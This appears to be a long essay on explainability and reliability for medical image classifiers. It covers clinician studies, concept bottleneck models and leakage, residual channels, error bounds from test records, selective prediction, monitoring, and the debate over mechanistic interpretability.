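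Individual results varied widely around the average. Six of the ten clinicians became more accurate with the explanations, three of them by about six or seven days. Four became less accurate, two of them by more than four days. One of these two wrote that the explanations made them lose interest in the algorithm's predictions and stop looking at them. Another clinician found that the highlighted regions were often unrelated to the picture. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would improve.

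Nicolson (2024) concludes in his thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, that explanations can reduce trust and performance if they don't match how users themselves decide. The clinicians' comments fit this account, but the published article presents the mismatch as a hypothesis, and the fall in trust was not statistically significant.

The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to copy its estimates. By the third stage, they failed to follow the network when its estimate was better than theirs about twice as often as they followed it when its estimate was worse. Their main problem was relying on the network too little, whereas participants in the bird studies relied on the classifier too much. An explanation that only made people more sceptical would have helped the participants in the bird studies but made the clinicians' estimates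 worse.

Other medical studies suggest that explanations have a small effect. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a network's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. Of the changes they made to their decisions because of the maps, 31% were for the worse. The review also finds that questionnaire studies usually report favourable opinions of heat maps, while the most rigorous studies report much less favourable results.

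*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Because the maps always came at the second reading, familiarity with the images could explain some of both gains. A map that marks a suspected tumour also gives much the same information as a prediction, so the radiologists may have improved without understanding why the network suspected a tumour. The sonographer study avoided this problem by first showing the predictions on their own.

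### When the explanation is thin or missing

For patient C, readable concepts accounted for only 0.4 of a margin of 2.5. In the bird studies, people who had an explanation for every prediction still accepted most of the wrong ones. This suggests that a fuller explanation would help patient C's doctor judge whether to accept the label less than the doctor might expect. A more complete explanation is not necessarily more useful either. Nicolson and colleagues simplified their network so that the four prototypes on screen represented 80% of its reasoning on average, up from 42%, but the benefit to the clinicians was still too small to detect.

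*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, reports an experiment in which participants studied a classifier's decisions on five pictures and then predicted its output on seven new ones. Seeing uninformative explanations during the study phase made their predictions worse than seeing none. If a heat map covers only the 0.4 for patient C, it would be safer to tell the doctor that most of the margin is unexplained than to show her the map alone.

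However, omitting the explanation does not make people careful, and a label alone can strongly sway even experts. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment where 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers chose an unusually high error rate, so these figures do not carry over directly to a hospital.

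A hospital therefore can't count on its doctors to discover a faulty classifier by examining one prediction at a time, with or without explanations. An investigator who already suspects the tag can do better with the spurious score, which requires no explanation and works equally well on a classifier whose internal representation nobody can read. An explanation would be most valuable before that point, when it could lead her to suspect the tag, but that is where the unwarned participants got the least help.

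## Does building a classifier from readable concepts solve the problem?

Most of the methods described so far are used to explain the decisions of an already trained classifier. The alternative is to build the classifier so that its decisions depend only on concepts people can read.

### Rudin's argument

The best-known case for building a classifier from readable concepts is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, usually cited as 2019). She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the black box, and argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If one matched the black box completely, people could use it instead. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user who cannot trust the explanation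 cannot trust the black box either.

An imitation of a model may use different features even if its predictions match almost perfectly. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in her data, so an imitation based on race could reproduce many of the predictions and give judges a false account of how the model works. She also finds heat maps uninformative because the maps for different classes can look essentially the same, as those for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" do on one photograph of a dog.

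Rudin calls it a "myth" that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could read the models, they found problems in the data, and fixing these significantly improved the predictions. In one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial product that uses more than 130 factors.

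Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version, in which the deployer has to prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. Rudin also suggests a weaker rule that would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

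Rudin's first argument does not apply to every explanation. If an investigator divides a margin into concept contributions and reports the remainder, the explanation is incomplete but not necessarily false. Most of her evidence also comes from tables, where a column such as age already means something to people, unlike a single pixel. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but maintains that designers can build some forms of it into a classifier without losing accuracy.

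### From picture to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck model is one way to follow this advice with pictures. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the design on grading osteoarthritis and identifying species of birds. It works as follows:

1. A network turns the picture into a score for each concept on a fixed list, usually between 0 and 1.
2. A second model, often just a weighted sum, computes the label from those scores and nothing else.
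3. A person can inspect the scores, overwrite any that are wrong, and run the second model again.

In symbols, f(x) = q(c(x)), where c turns the picture x into concept scores and q turns the scores into a label.

Suppose a chest X-ray model computes its margin for pneumonia as 2.0 × cloudiness + 1.2 × blur − 1.0. An X-ray with a cloudiness of 0.8 and a blur of 0.5 gets a margin of 1.2 and the label "pneumonia". A radiologist sees that what the model scored as cloudiness is only the shadow of a rib and sets cloudiness to 0. The margin falls to −0.4, and the label changes to "no pneumonia". Koh and colleagues found that such corrections can improve accuracy substantially.

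Unlike with concepts found after training, the unexplained remainder is zero for every picture, because only the concept scores reach the second model.

Someone has to label the concepts in the training pictures. CUB, the standard collection of bird photographs, has 11,788 pictures of 200 species, with yes-or-no labels for 312 properties, of which Koh and colleagues kept 112. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes two ways of training with such labels. In independent training, the network learns to predict the concepts from the pictures, and a second model separately learns to predict the species from the true concept labels. In joint training, the two learn together, and the second model receives the concept probabilities that the network predicts. Joint training therefore rewards concept scores for leading to the right species as well as for matching the concept.

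### Names that cover other information

A concept score can lead to the right label for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that several research groups have shown that unwanted information can pass through the bottleneck in this way, a problem called leakage.

Suppose a network gives every X-ray with a cloudy patch a cloudiness score of 0.9 if it has the hospital tag and 0.7 if it does not. The second model computes the margin as 20 × (cloudiness − 0.8), so tagged X-rays get 2 and untagged ones get −2. A doctor would correctly read both 0.9 and 0.7 as "cloudy patch present", but nothing on her screen would show that the tag determined the label.

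An investigator can detect leakage by checking whether a model does better than its concepts should allow. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives results for a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, with the list of concepts cut from 85 to 9. A linear classifier given the true values of the nine concepts was right 76.2% of the time. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score, was right 91.9% of the time from the pictures alone. The lists evidently carried more than the nine concepts, which the designers of such models intend, to make up for missing concepts. A better way of combining the nine true values might explain part of the gap, but models that could pass on only a yes or no for each concept reached about 68%.

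This comparison can miss leakage if the network is bad at recognising concepts. On the bird photographs, with the list cut to 22 concepts, accuracy was 84.9% with the true values and only 64.8% with the concept embedding model, so the comparison shows no sign of leakage. But a yes-or-no bottleneck with the same 22 concepts reached 47.9%, so the embeddings were probably carrying extra information here too. That 17-point difference may not all be leakage, because a score of 0.6 can express real uncertainty about a concept, and rounding it to "yes" removes that uncertainty along with any leaked information.

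A more drastic check is to make the concept layer random. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, cite two earlier papers in which models with a random concept layer still reached high accuracy. The arithmetic is simple. Take a class with the weight vector (3, 4), so that a representation (z₁, z₂) gets a logit of 3z₁ + 4z₂. Now define "cloudy patch" as z₁ + z₂ and "blurred edge" as z₁ − z₂, which are arbitrary mixtures. Then

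3.5 × "cloudy patch" − 0.5 × "blurred edge" = 3z₁ + 4z₂

The named parts add up exactly to the original logit, but their medical names are meaningless. When the concepts are random mixtures of the numbers in the representation, they can almost always reproduce the logit this way if there are at least as many concepts as numbers.

One remedy is to limit how many concepts can count towards each decision. Shi and colleagues compared their model with four older designs under a limit of five concepts per decision. On ImageNet, the older designs were right between 3.8% and 59.7% of the time, and their model was right 70.5% of the time.

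### What the concepts leave out

If designers prevent leakage, the label has to come from the concepts alone, and these may not be enough. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, start from a standard inequality:

I(Y;Z) ≥ I(Y;C)

Y is the true label, Z is the representation, and C is the list of concept scores that a program computes from Z. The mutual information I(Y;Z) measures, in bits, how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y.

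The proof takes two steps. Anyone who has Z can compute C, so C adds nothing to Z, and the two together contain I(Y;Z) bits about the label. The same total equals the information in C plus whatever Z adds for someone who already knows C:

I(Y;Z) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;Z | C)

The last term is never negative, which proves the inequality. It is also exactly what the concepts leave out.

Suppose four conditions are equally common and the representation distinguishes all of them, which takes 2 bits. The only concept is "cloudy patch", which is present in two of the conditions and absent in the other two, so it supplies 1 bit. A second model working from that concept alone cannot recover the other bit, however complicated the model is, so its best guess will be right half the time.

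The last term of the inequality is zero if the concepts keep everything in Z that bears on the label, so using readable concepts does not always reduce accuracy. Rudin's claim about accuracy is, in effect, that designers can often find such concepts. The inequality does not apply to concepts that a person supplies. A radiologist who corrects a score uses her own view of the X-ray and can add information that the representation never contained.

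When the list of concepts is not enough, designers often add a residual channel: extra numbers passed to the second model that don't belong to any named concept. In the simplest version, the margin is the concepts' contribution plus a residual. Patient C's margin might be 0.4 from the concepts plus 2.1 from the residual. The residual again leaves part of the margin unexplained, although a program can now report how much for every X-ray.

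### Correcting a concept when there is a residual

A residual can make corrections useless. If it also carries information about the cloudy patch, the classifier can still use that information after a doctor sets cloudiness to 0.

Marcou and colleagues therefore update the residual whenever someone corrects a concept. Their model works with logits, which it later converts to probabilities, and treats the logits of all the concepts and of 20 residual variables as jointly Gaussian. For each picture, it estimates how these quantities vary together. With one concept and one residual variable, a correction shifts the average residual logit by

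(covariance ÷ variance of the concept) × (corrected logit − predicted logit)

Suppose the covariance is 0.6 and the variance is 1. The model predicts a logit of 2 for "cloudy patch", and the radiologist corrects it to −2. The residual logit shifts by 0.6 × (−4) = −2.4. If it was 1.5, it falls to −0.9, and its probability drops from 82% to 29%. If the covariance were zero, the correction would not change the residual logit.

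The table shows accuracy before any corrections, with the full lists of concepts and with the shortened ones.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Concepts only | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Concepts and residual | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

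With full lists, restricting the model to concepts lowers accuracy by at most about one point, which supports Rudin's argument. With short lists, it lowers accuracy by 16 points on birds and 24 on animals, and adding the residual restores the lost accuracy. Most of the accuracy above the concepts-only model then depends on numbers that nobody can interpret. Small differences in the table are weak evidence, because the unrestricted network scored four points lower on birds when only the list of concepts had changed.

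Even with the residual, accuracy rose above 90% when Marcou and colleagues corrected all 22 bird concepts. The linear classifier was less accurate than this with the true concepts, so the residual contributed something useful. But the improvement depended on a training penalty for getting the label wrong after a correction. Without the penalty, and with 500 residual variables instead of 20, correcting the concepts left accuracy almost unchanged. The two versions predicted the concepts about equally well, so a person looking at the concept scores could not have told which version was using them to choose the label.

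The update is also only as reliable as the correlations it uses. Suppose a residual variable responds to the hospital tag, and tags usually appeared with cloudy patches in training. Setting "cloudy patch" to absent would lower the residual, even though the tag is still in the picture. This would help patient D, who is healthy but has a tagged X-ray. At a hospital that tags every picture, however, the correlation would not hold.

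### Two rules for residuals

Barbiero and colleagues propose that a residual should satisfy two conditions, isolation and consistency.

Isolation means that the residual must not affect how the concept part learns. For example, a model might recognise apples by roundness and size, with a residual that can use texture. If texture is the easier clue, the residual soon predicts the label by itself, and the concept part stops improving. To avoid this, the designer trains the concept part on its own errors and lets the residual learn only what the concept part leaves unexplained. Switching off the residual then leaves exactly the model that training on concepts alone would have produced.

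Consistency means that a correction must have the same effect with or without the residual. If setting roundness to zero lowers the concept part's logit by 0.5, it must also lower the full model's logit by 0.5.

Barbiero and colleagues tested residuals on small language models, not image classifiers. On average, changing a concept had about a third as much effect in a model with an unconstrained residual as in a model with no residual. In a model built to follow the two rules, the effect was about twice as large as in the unconstrained one.

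The paper concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design", but its results suggest something weaker. The concepts-only model's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was more than ten times that of an unrestricted model. The residual closed most of that gap, but switching it off returned perplexity to roughly the concepts-only level, so the readable part had not become more accurate. The rules keep the readable part intact and make it possible to see how much it contributes.

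If the model were consistent, removing every concept would be certain to lower patient C's margin by the full 0.4. The label would still be "pneumonia", and the doctor could neither interpret nor correct the remaining margin of 2.1.

### Five concepts and no residual

Shi and colleagues attach one concept layer to CLIP's image encoder and another to its text encoder, with no residual. The first layer scores how strongly each concept appears in the image, and the second scores how closely each concept relates to a class name. For each class, the model multiplies the two scores for each concept, adds the five largest products, and rescales the sum. It then chooses the class with the highest result as the label.

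On the bird photographs, the model chose among 370 concepts and was right 76.46% of the time. Keeping only the five highest-ranked concepts for each prediction gave the same accuracy. This follows almost directly from the design, because the model never adds up more than five concepts, though Shi and colleagues take it as a sign that the five capture most of the evidence behind the decision. With five concepts drawn at random from those that counted in favour of the prediction, accuracy was 75.04%. It was similar because only about ten concepts are usually involved, so the two sets overlap.

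Keeping only the top three concepts gave an accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 57.2% for three random ones. Removing the top three reduced accuracy to 7.6%, compared with 27.2% after removing three at random. The ranking therefore identifies the concepts that the model's decisions depend on most.

The accuracy lost by restricting a classifier to readable concepts varies with the task and the network. The "unrestricted" column below shows results for a linear classifier trained on the same version of CLIP.

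| Pictures | Unrestricted | Five concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| ImageNet | 83.9% | 81.9% |
| Textures | 82.1% | 75.6% |
| Birds | 84.5% | 75.0% |

With four other networks in place of CLIP, the loss in accuracy on birds was 1.5 to 5.9 points. Accuracy fell much further, from 62.3% to 36.3%, when the model had to use a general list of 15,000 concepts and had not trained on the bird photographs. Shi and colleagues suspect that the list lacked the details that distinguish one bird from another, so even a very long list can be incomplete for a particular task.

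In the earlier table, the unrestricted network of Marcou and colleagues classified at best 68.6% of the birds correctly, far below the 84.5% here. A concept model may therefore match a black box only because that black box is weak.

### When a readable concept is wrong

In a concept bottleneck model, the concept scores explain the label, but the scores themselves remain unexplained. The network that computes them from the picture is an ordinary image classifier, and it is as hard to interpret as any other.

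The unexplained step, detecting the concepts, also causes most of the errors. The true values of all 112 bird concepts identify every species, but a bottleneck limited to yes-or-no values was right only 69.6% of the time, so nearly all of its mistakes must have come from wrongly detected concepts. For a typical concept, the network ranked a picture with the property above one without it about 98% of the time, but small errors accumulate across many concepts. If a network detected each of 22 concepts correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 22 right on only 51% of pictures (0.97²²).

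The concept labels used in training can also be wrong, especially when another AI model supplies them. Shi and colleagues used an object detector, and later tested it on 236 pairs of descriptions such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee". It accepted 97% of the false descriptions, apparently because the dog and the frisbee were both in the image. Barbiero and colleagues showed three vision-language models pairs of pictures with different amounts of red. The models often ranked the pictures wrongly, and two of them could give different answers depending on the order of the pictures.

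A concept's name may be a poor description of what its score measures. In an automated check of 60 bird concepts, GPT-4o judged that the highest-scoring pictures matched the concept's name 66.7% of the time, compared with 30.8% for random pictures. In one ImageNet error, Shi and colleagues' model classified a picture as "barbershop" largely because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture contained no such sign.

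Shi and colleagues also tested the concept names by raising the scores of concepts that the detector had found in each picture. Accuracy on birds rose from 76.5% to 83.2%, but fell to 53.5% when they shuffled which score belonged to which concept, so the names matter to the decision. The rise is harder to interpret because the detector's training labels came from searching each picture only for concepts listed for its true class. If the test labels were made the same way, the raised scores partly revealed the correct class.

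People often disagree about whether a concept explanation is any good. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 900 comparisons between two concept models' explanations for the same picture. All three agreed on only 31.4% of them. They also point out that even a correct prediction can come with concepts that are generic, spurious or poorly supported by the picture.

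In medicine, a spurious concept is the greater danger. Rudin describes a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-rays, which identified the scanner rather than the disease. She argues that an interpretable model would have exposed this. A concept bottleneck would expose it if "portable" were on its list of concepts, because the word would then appear among the reasons for the label. If the list contained only medical concepts, the network could still rely on the word by raising its score for "cloudy patch" whenever "portable" appeared.

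A doctor could catch some of these errors. If the network gives patient D's X-ray a cloudiness of 0.9, she can look at the lungs and see that they are clear. If she saw only a margin of 2.5, she would not know to check for cloudiness. Checking the concepts would not reveal the problem for patient C if the patch is real but the network inferred it from the word, or for patient B, whose concepts are correct but whose diagnosis is wrong.

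A hospital that finds "portable" among the concepts can delete it, but the other scores may still carry the same information. To check, an investigator can paint out the word on a set of X-rays and recompute the concept scores. If the cloudiness score falls, the model is still using the word through a score that is labeled as a medical finding.

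## Can a good test record replace an explanation?

Painting out part of a picture and running the classifier again is a test that works even when nobody can read the classifier's internal representation. A hospital might therefore try to do without explanations. It would compare the classifier's labels with confirmed diagnoses and, if enough were right, use the classifier much as it uses a drug with good trial results.

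### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Some treatments with a convincing explanation have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

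A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because engineers know most of the relevant causes. Medical knowledge has far more gaps, so the results of a careful trial are often more reliable than the theory behind the treatment. On this view, a hospital that rejects the more accurate of two classifiers because nobody can explain it accepts extra missed diagnoses for the sake of an understanding that medicine often does without. (If an equally accurate readable model exists, as Rudin argues it often does, the hospital does not face this choice.)

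The comparison with drugs sets a higher standard than most classifiers meet. A good drug trial compares the drug with the existing treatment and measures what happens to patients, and doctors then prescribe it for particular conditions. A typical classifier test only measures how many labels are right on stored pictures. A pill also contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas the pictures a classifier receives depend on local scanners, software and tagging habits.

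### Reliability as a reason for belief

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends a general version of this argument, called computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives correct results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process.

Reliabilists also argue that explanations achieve less than they seem to. Suppose a second program draws heat maps to explain a classifier. A doctor who finds a map convincing still needs a reason to believe that it describes the classifier, and the second program may be as hard to understand as the first. Explaining it with a third program would raise the same problem again. An investigator can stop this regress by painting out the highlighted region and measuring the change in the margin. But then the reason to trust the map is a test result,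 which a reliabilist can accept.

A record of correct labels is only part of what Durán and Jongsma mean by reliability. They list four grounds for calling a system reliable:

- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
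- the judgement of experts.

They then add transparency, calling it necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

Durán and Jongsma also separate believing a result from acting on it. If a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection, some doctors will give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others will wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept some of Durán and Jongsma's argument in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, but still see reasons for fear. They begin with this gap between justified belief and justified action.

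A classifier can be highly accurate without being reliable in this sense. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) discusses a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell from identity photographs whether people were criminals. Its AUROC was 0.954, which Durán treats as its accuracy. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting.

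Durán still counts the network as unreliable. He points out that the ancient Earth-centred model of the planets also made accurate predictions. Rejecting the network requires asking where the photographs came from and whether a face could show that a person is a criminal. These questions cannot be answered from accuracy figures, but answering them does not require an explanation of the network's internal representation.

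### What 3,000 correct labels prove

A test can establish something precise about how often a classifier is wrong. Suppose a hospital tests one on 3,000 independent images and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, each label has a probability of 1 − p of being right, so the chance of a perfect record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, and lower for any higher error rate. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound after n images without an error is 3/n.

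The 95% means that if many hospitals ran such tests and calculated their bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true error rate. The 95% is not the probability that a particular patient's label is right.

The images have to be independent. If the 3,000 came from 300 patients, with ten nearly identical images each, the hospital would in effect have tested 300 cases, and the bound would be about 1%. The hospital also has to choose the classifier before the test. Suppose a company has 20 classifiers that each mislabel 0.1% of images, with unrelated errors. Each has a 5% chance of a perfect record, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a perfect record. If the company presents only that classifier, its perfect record is much weaker evidence.

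An overall bound can also hide problems in a small group. If only 30 of the 3,000 images came from a portable scanner, the bound for that scanner is about 9.5%, almost a hundred times the overall bound.

None of these calculations depends on whether anyone can explain the labels. In the earlier example, the classifier labeled 980 of 1,000 X-rays correctly and its predictions were mostly unexplained. The upper bound on its error rate is about 2.9%. A hospital that continued to see the same kinds of X-ray could rely on that bound, whatever caused the unexplained remainders.

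### A valid bound at the wrong hospital

Now suppose that a classifier relies on a shortcut, meaning a spurious signal that it uses in place of medical evidence. The signal is present in 98% of the test images. The classifier is right 99% of the time when the signal is present and 55% of the time when it is missing. Its test accuracy is

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.55 = 0.981

or 98.1%. At a second hospital, the signal is present in only half the images. If nothing else changes, the accuracy there is

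0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.77

or 77%. The table shows the expected results for 3,000 images at each hospital, with errors rounded to whole numbers.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the signal | 2,940 | 1,500 |
| Errors on these images | 29 | 15 |
| Images without the signal | 60 | 1,500 |
| Errors on these images | 27 | 675 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.1% | 77% |

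The classifier made 56 errors on 3,000 images at the first hospital, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on its error rate. That bound is valid for images drawn the same way, but the error rate at the second hospital is 23%.

The first hospital's results contain evidence of the problem, because almost half the errors come from 2% of the images. Sorting the images by the signal would make this obvious, but people have no reason to do that unless they already know about the signal. Looking through the 56 errors might help if the signal is as obvious as a hospital tag. It would help much less if the classifier relies on a pattern that people cannot see, or on the meaningless-looking fragments found in studies of overinterpretation.

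If every test image had the signal, even sorting the images would not help, because there would be none without the signal to compare them with. The classifier could also do worse at the second hospital than the calculation suggests. It is right 55% of the time when the signal is missing, but a signal that points to the wrong label, such as the tag on patient D's X-ray, could make it wrong most of the time.

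### Letting the classifier decline

Sending low-scoring labels to a person is called selective prediction, and it can come with a guarantee. The hospital fixes the threshold, applies it to new images with known diagnoses, and calculates an upper bound on the error rate for the accepted labels alone. If the classifier accepts 3,000 of 4,000 images and labels them all correctly, that bound is about 0.1%, regardless of how it would have done on the other 1,000.

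A hospital that tries several thresholds and keeps the best one has to allow for the chance that it did well by luck. A simple correction is to divide the 5% risk by the number of thresholds tried. With 20 thresholds, the risk allowed for each is 0.25%, and the bound on the error rate after 3,000 correct labels doubles to about 0.2%.

The guarantee covers the average error rate among accepted labels. It may not hold for a particular patient or scanner, and it applies only if future images resemble the tested ones.

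Selective prediction can reduce the harm from a shortcut if the classifier is less confident when the signal is missing. Suppose the threshold accepts every image with the signal but only a tenth of those without it, and accuracy within each group stays the same. At the first hospital, the classifier then accepts 98.2% of images and is right on 98.9% of them. At the second, it accepts 55% and is right on 95%. A guarantee of at most 2% errors would hold at the first hospital and fail at the second, although 95% is much better than the 77% accuracy there without selection. If the classifier is equally confident without the signal, the threshold accepts the same share of both groups, and accuracy at the second hospital stays at 77%.

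### Stress tests and monitoring

A stress test deliberately uses images on which the classifier might fail. If an investigator suspects that the classifier relies on the signal, ten images without it are probably enough to reveal the problem. A classifier that is right on 55% of such images has a 0.25% chance of labelling all ten correctly. She would need about 500 random images from the first hospital to find ten without the signal.

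Stress tests can show that a classifier with a good record does worse when the images change, as Mouton and colleagues found when they corrupted retinal scans. But someone has to choose which changes to test, because testing every combination is impractical. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether an image has a tag or comes from a portable scanner, give about a million combinations. Testing each on 3,000 images would take about 3 billion images.

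Monitoring continues the test while the classifier is in use. At the second hospital, about 23 of the first 100 confirmed diagnoses would contradict the classifier, and staff would soon notice because the test led them to expect only 2. A rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would be much harder to detect, because even 3,000 patients would produce only about 6 errors instead of 3. With selective prediction, staff can also track the share of images the classifier declines, which requires no diagnoses and rises from about 2% to 45% in the example.

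Monitoring detects errors only after they have affected patients, and only if someone finds out the right diagnosis. A hospital that orders further tests only for patients the classifier labels "pneumonia" will discover false alarms but not missed cases. If doctors tend to agree with the classifier, some of its errors will enter the records as confirmed diagnoses.

A hospital that uses all of these methods still has to assume that its reference diagnoses are mostly right, that its stress tests include the changes that matter, and that the images will not change faster than staff can detect the resulting errors.

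### Evidence from outside the test

Some of the evidence for those assumptions can come from medicine. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model people cannot follow is "link uncertainty", rather than the model's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to describe.

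Sullivan compares two equally opaque networks. One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin, and doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. The other predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time and a gay woman from a straight woman 83% of the time. Its developers suggested that the results supported a theory linking sexual orientation to hormones before birth. But they also noted that many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming, which has nothing to do with the theory.

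Outside evidence of this kind makes a good test result more believable, but it does not show how a particular network reached its labels. Doctors know that cancer can be visible in the skin, yet the skin-cancer classifier still relied on rulers. Sullivan accepts that someone has to rule out such cases and suggests using heat maps to look for them. Her argument therefore still relies on a rough explanation of the classifier.

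Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, agrees that a record of success matters, but she also wants access to the process, partly because this makes malfunctions easier to find. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules.
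- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved.

Someone can trace every number in a neural network and still not know why it produced a label, so access to the calculation does not guarantee functional transparency. Run transparency is often easier to get, and it can show whether a test record still applies. Suppose a hospital tested its classifier on full-size X-rays, but the software in daily use shrinks them first. The classifier has not changed, but the test record no longer reflects how the hospital uses it. An engineer can discover the resizing from the software's logs without interpreting the internal representation.

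One of Creel's examples supports testing a system rather than looking inside it. Cosmologists found errors in standard software by comparing the results of two packages. Her argument is strongest when nobody can independently check a system's answers, as with many scientific simulations. It is weaker for medical diagnoses, which doctors can often confirm later.

### Does safety require understanding the whole system?

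Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that a good test record cannot replace an explanation, because nobody can test every input that a system might receive. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to identify the working parts of a trained network and how they interact, much as biologists study an organism.

Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. If someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. They argue that no one could have predicted this mistake from ordinary reliability testing. Researchers who examined the network found units that respond to both images and text, which makes the mistake easy to explain and to predict in new cases. An airport weapons scanner with a similar weakness could be dangerous.

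The CLIP example supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Knowing about a few units was enough to predict the problem without understanding the whole network. Once someone has thought of the problem, they can test for it with just a pen and a sticker. The explanation is valuable mainly because it suggests a test that people might not otherwise have tried.

In their main case study, Chris Olah and colleagues traced how the early layers of Inception-V1 detect curves, a calculation that involves about 50,000 parameters. To check their account, they built a replacement for the curve detectors by setting its weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is strong evidence that they understood how the network detects curves, but detecting curves is only an early step towards recognising an object.

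AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that more than a decade of interpretability research has produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. Its examples include heat maps that barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. They had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In another DeepMind study, researchers spent months identifying units that seemed to perform a task in a large language model, but the units did less well when the task's format changed slightly.

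The commentary also gives a theoretical reason for pessimism. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. Any explanation that short would leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are. The commentary recommends studying patterns of activity across many units instead of trying to trace individual mechanisms.

Kästner and Crook's paper predates the commentary but partly answers it. The curve study passed a demanding test, which counts against the claim that nothing in the field has held up. Kästner and Crook also define mechanistic interpretability broadly enough to include the approach the commentary recommends, so part of the disagreement is about what the term covers.

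The argument about size is convincing for complete explanations, but a doctor may need only one sentence, such as "this label depends on the hospital tag". Partial knowledge can also improve a classifier, as it did when Doumanoglou and colleagues suppressed the concept that matched the printed word "rook". Unusual cases are a problem for test records too, because a random test includes few of them. The commentary gives a hospital a good reason not to wait for a complete explanation, but it does not show that a test record is enough.

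### Where an explanation adds evidence

An explanation can help most when a spurious signal matches the label in every available image. Suppose every pneumonia X-ray has the hospital tag and no other X-ray does. A classifier that detects the tag and one that detects diseased lungs could both have perfect records, and more images from the same source would not tell them apart. If a heat map highlights the tag, an investigator has a reason to paint it out and test whether the classifier's decisions change. If the signal is a texture too faint to see, she may have to find it in the internal representation before she can run a similar test.

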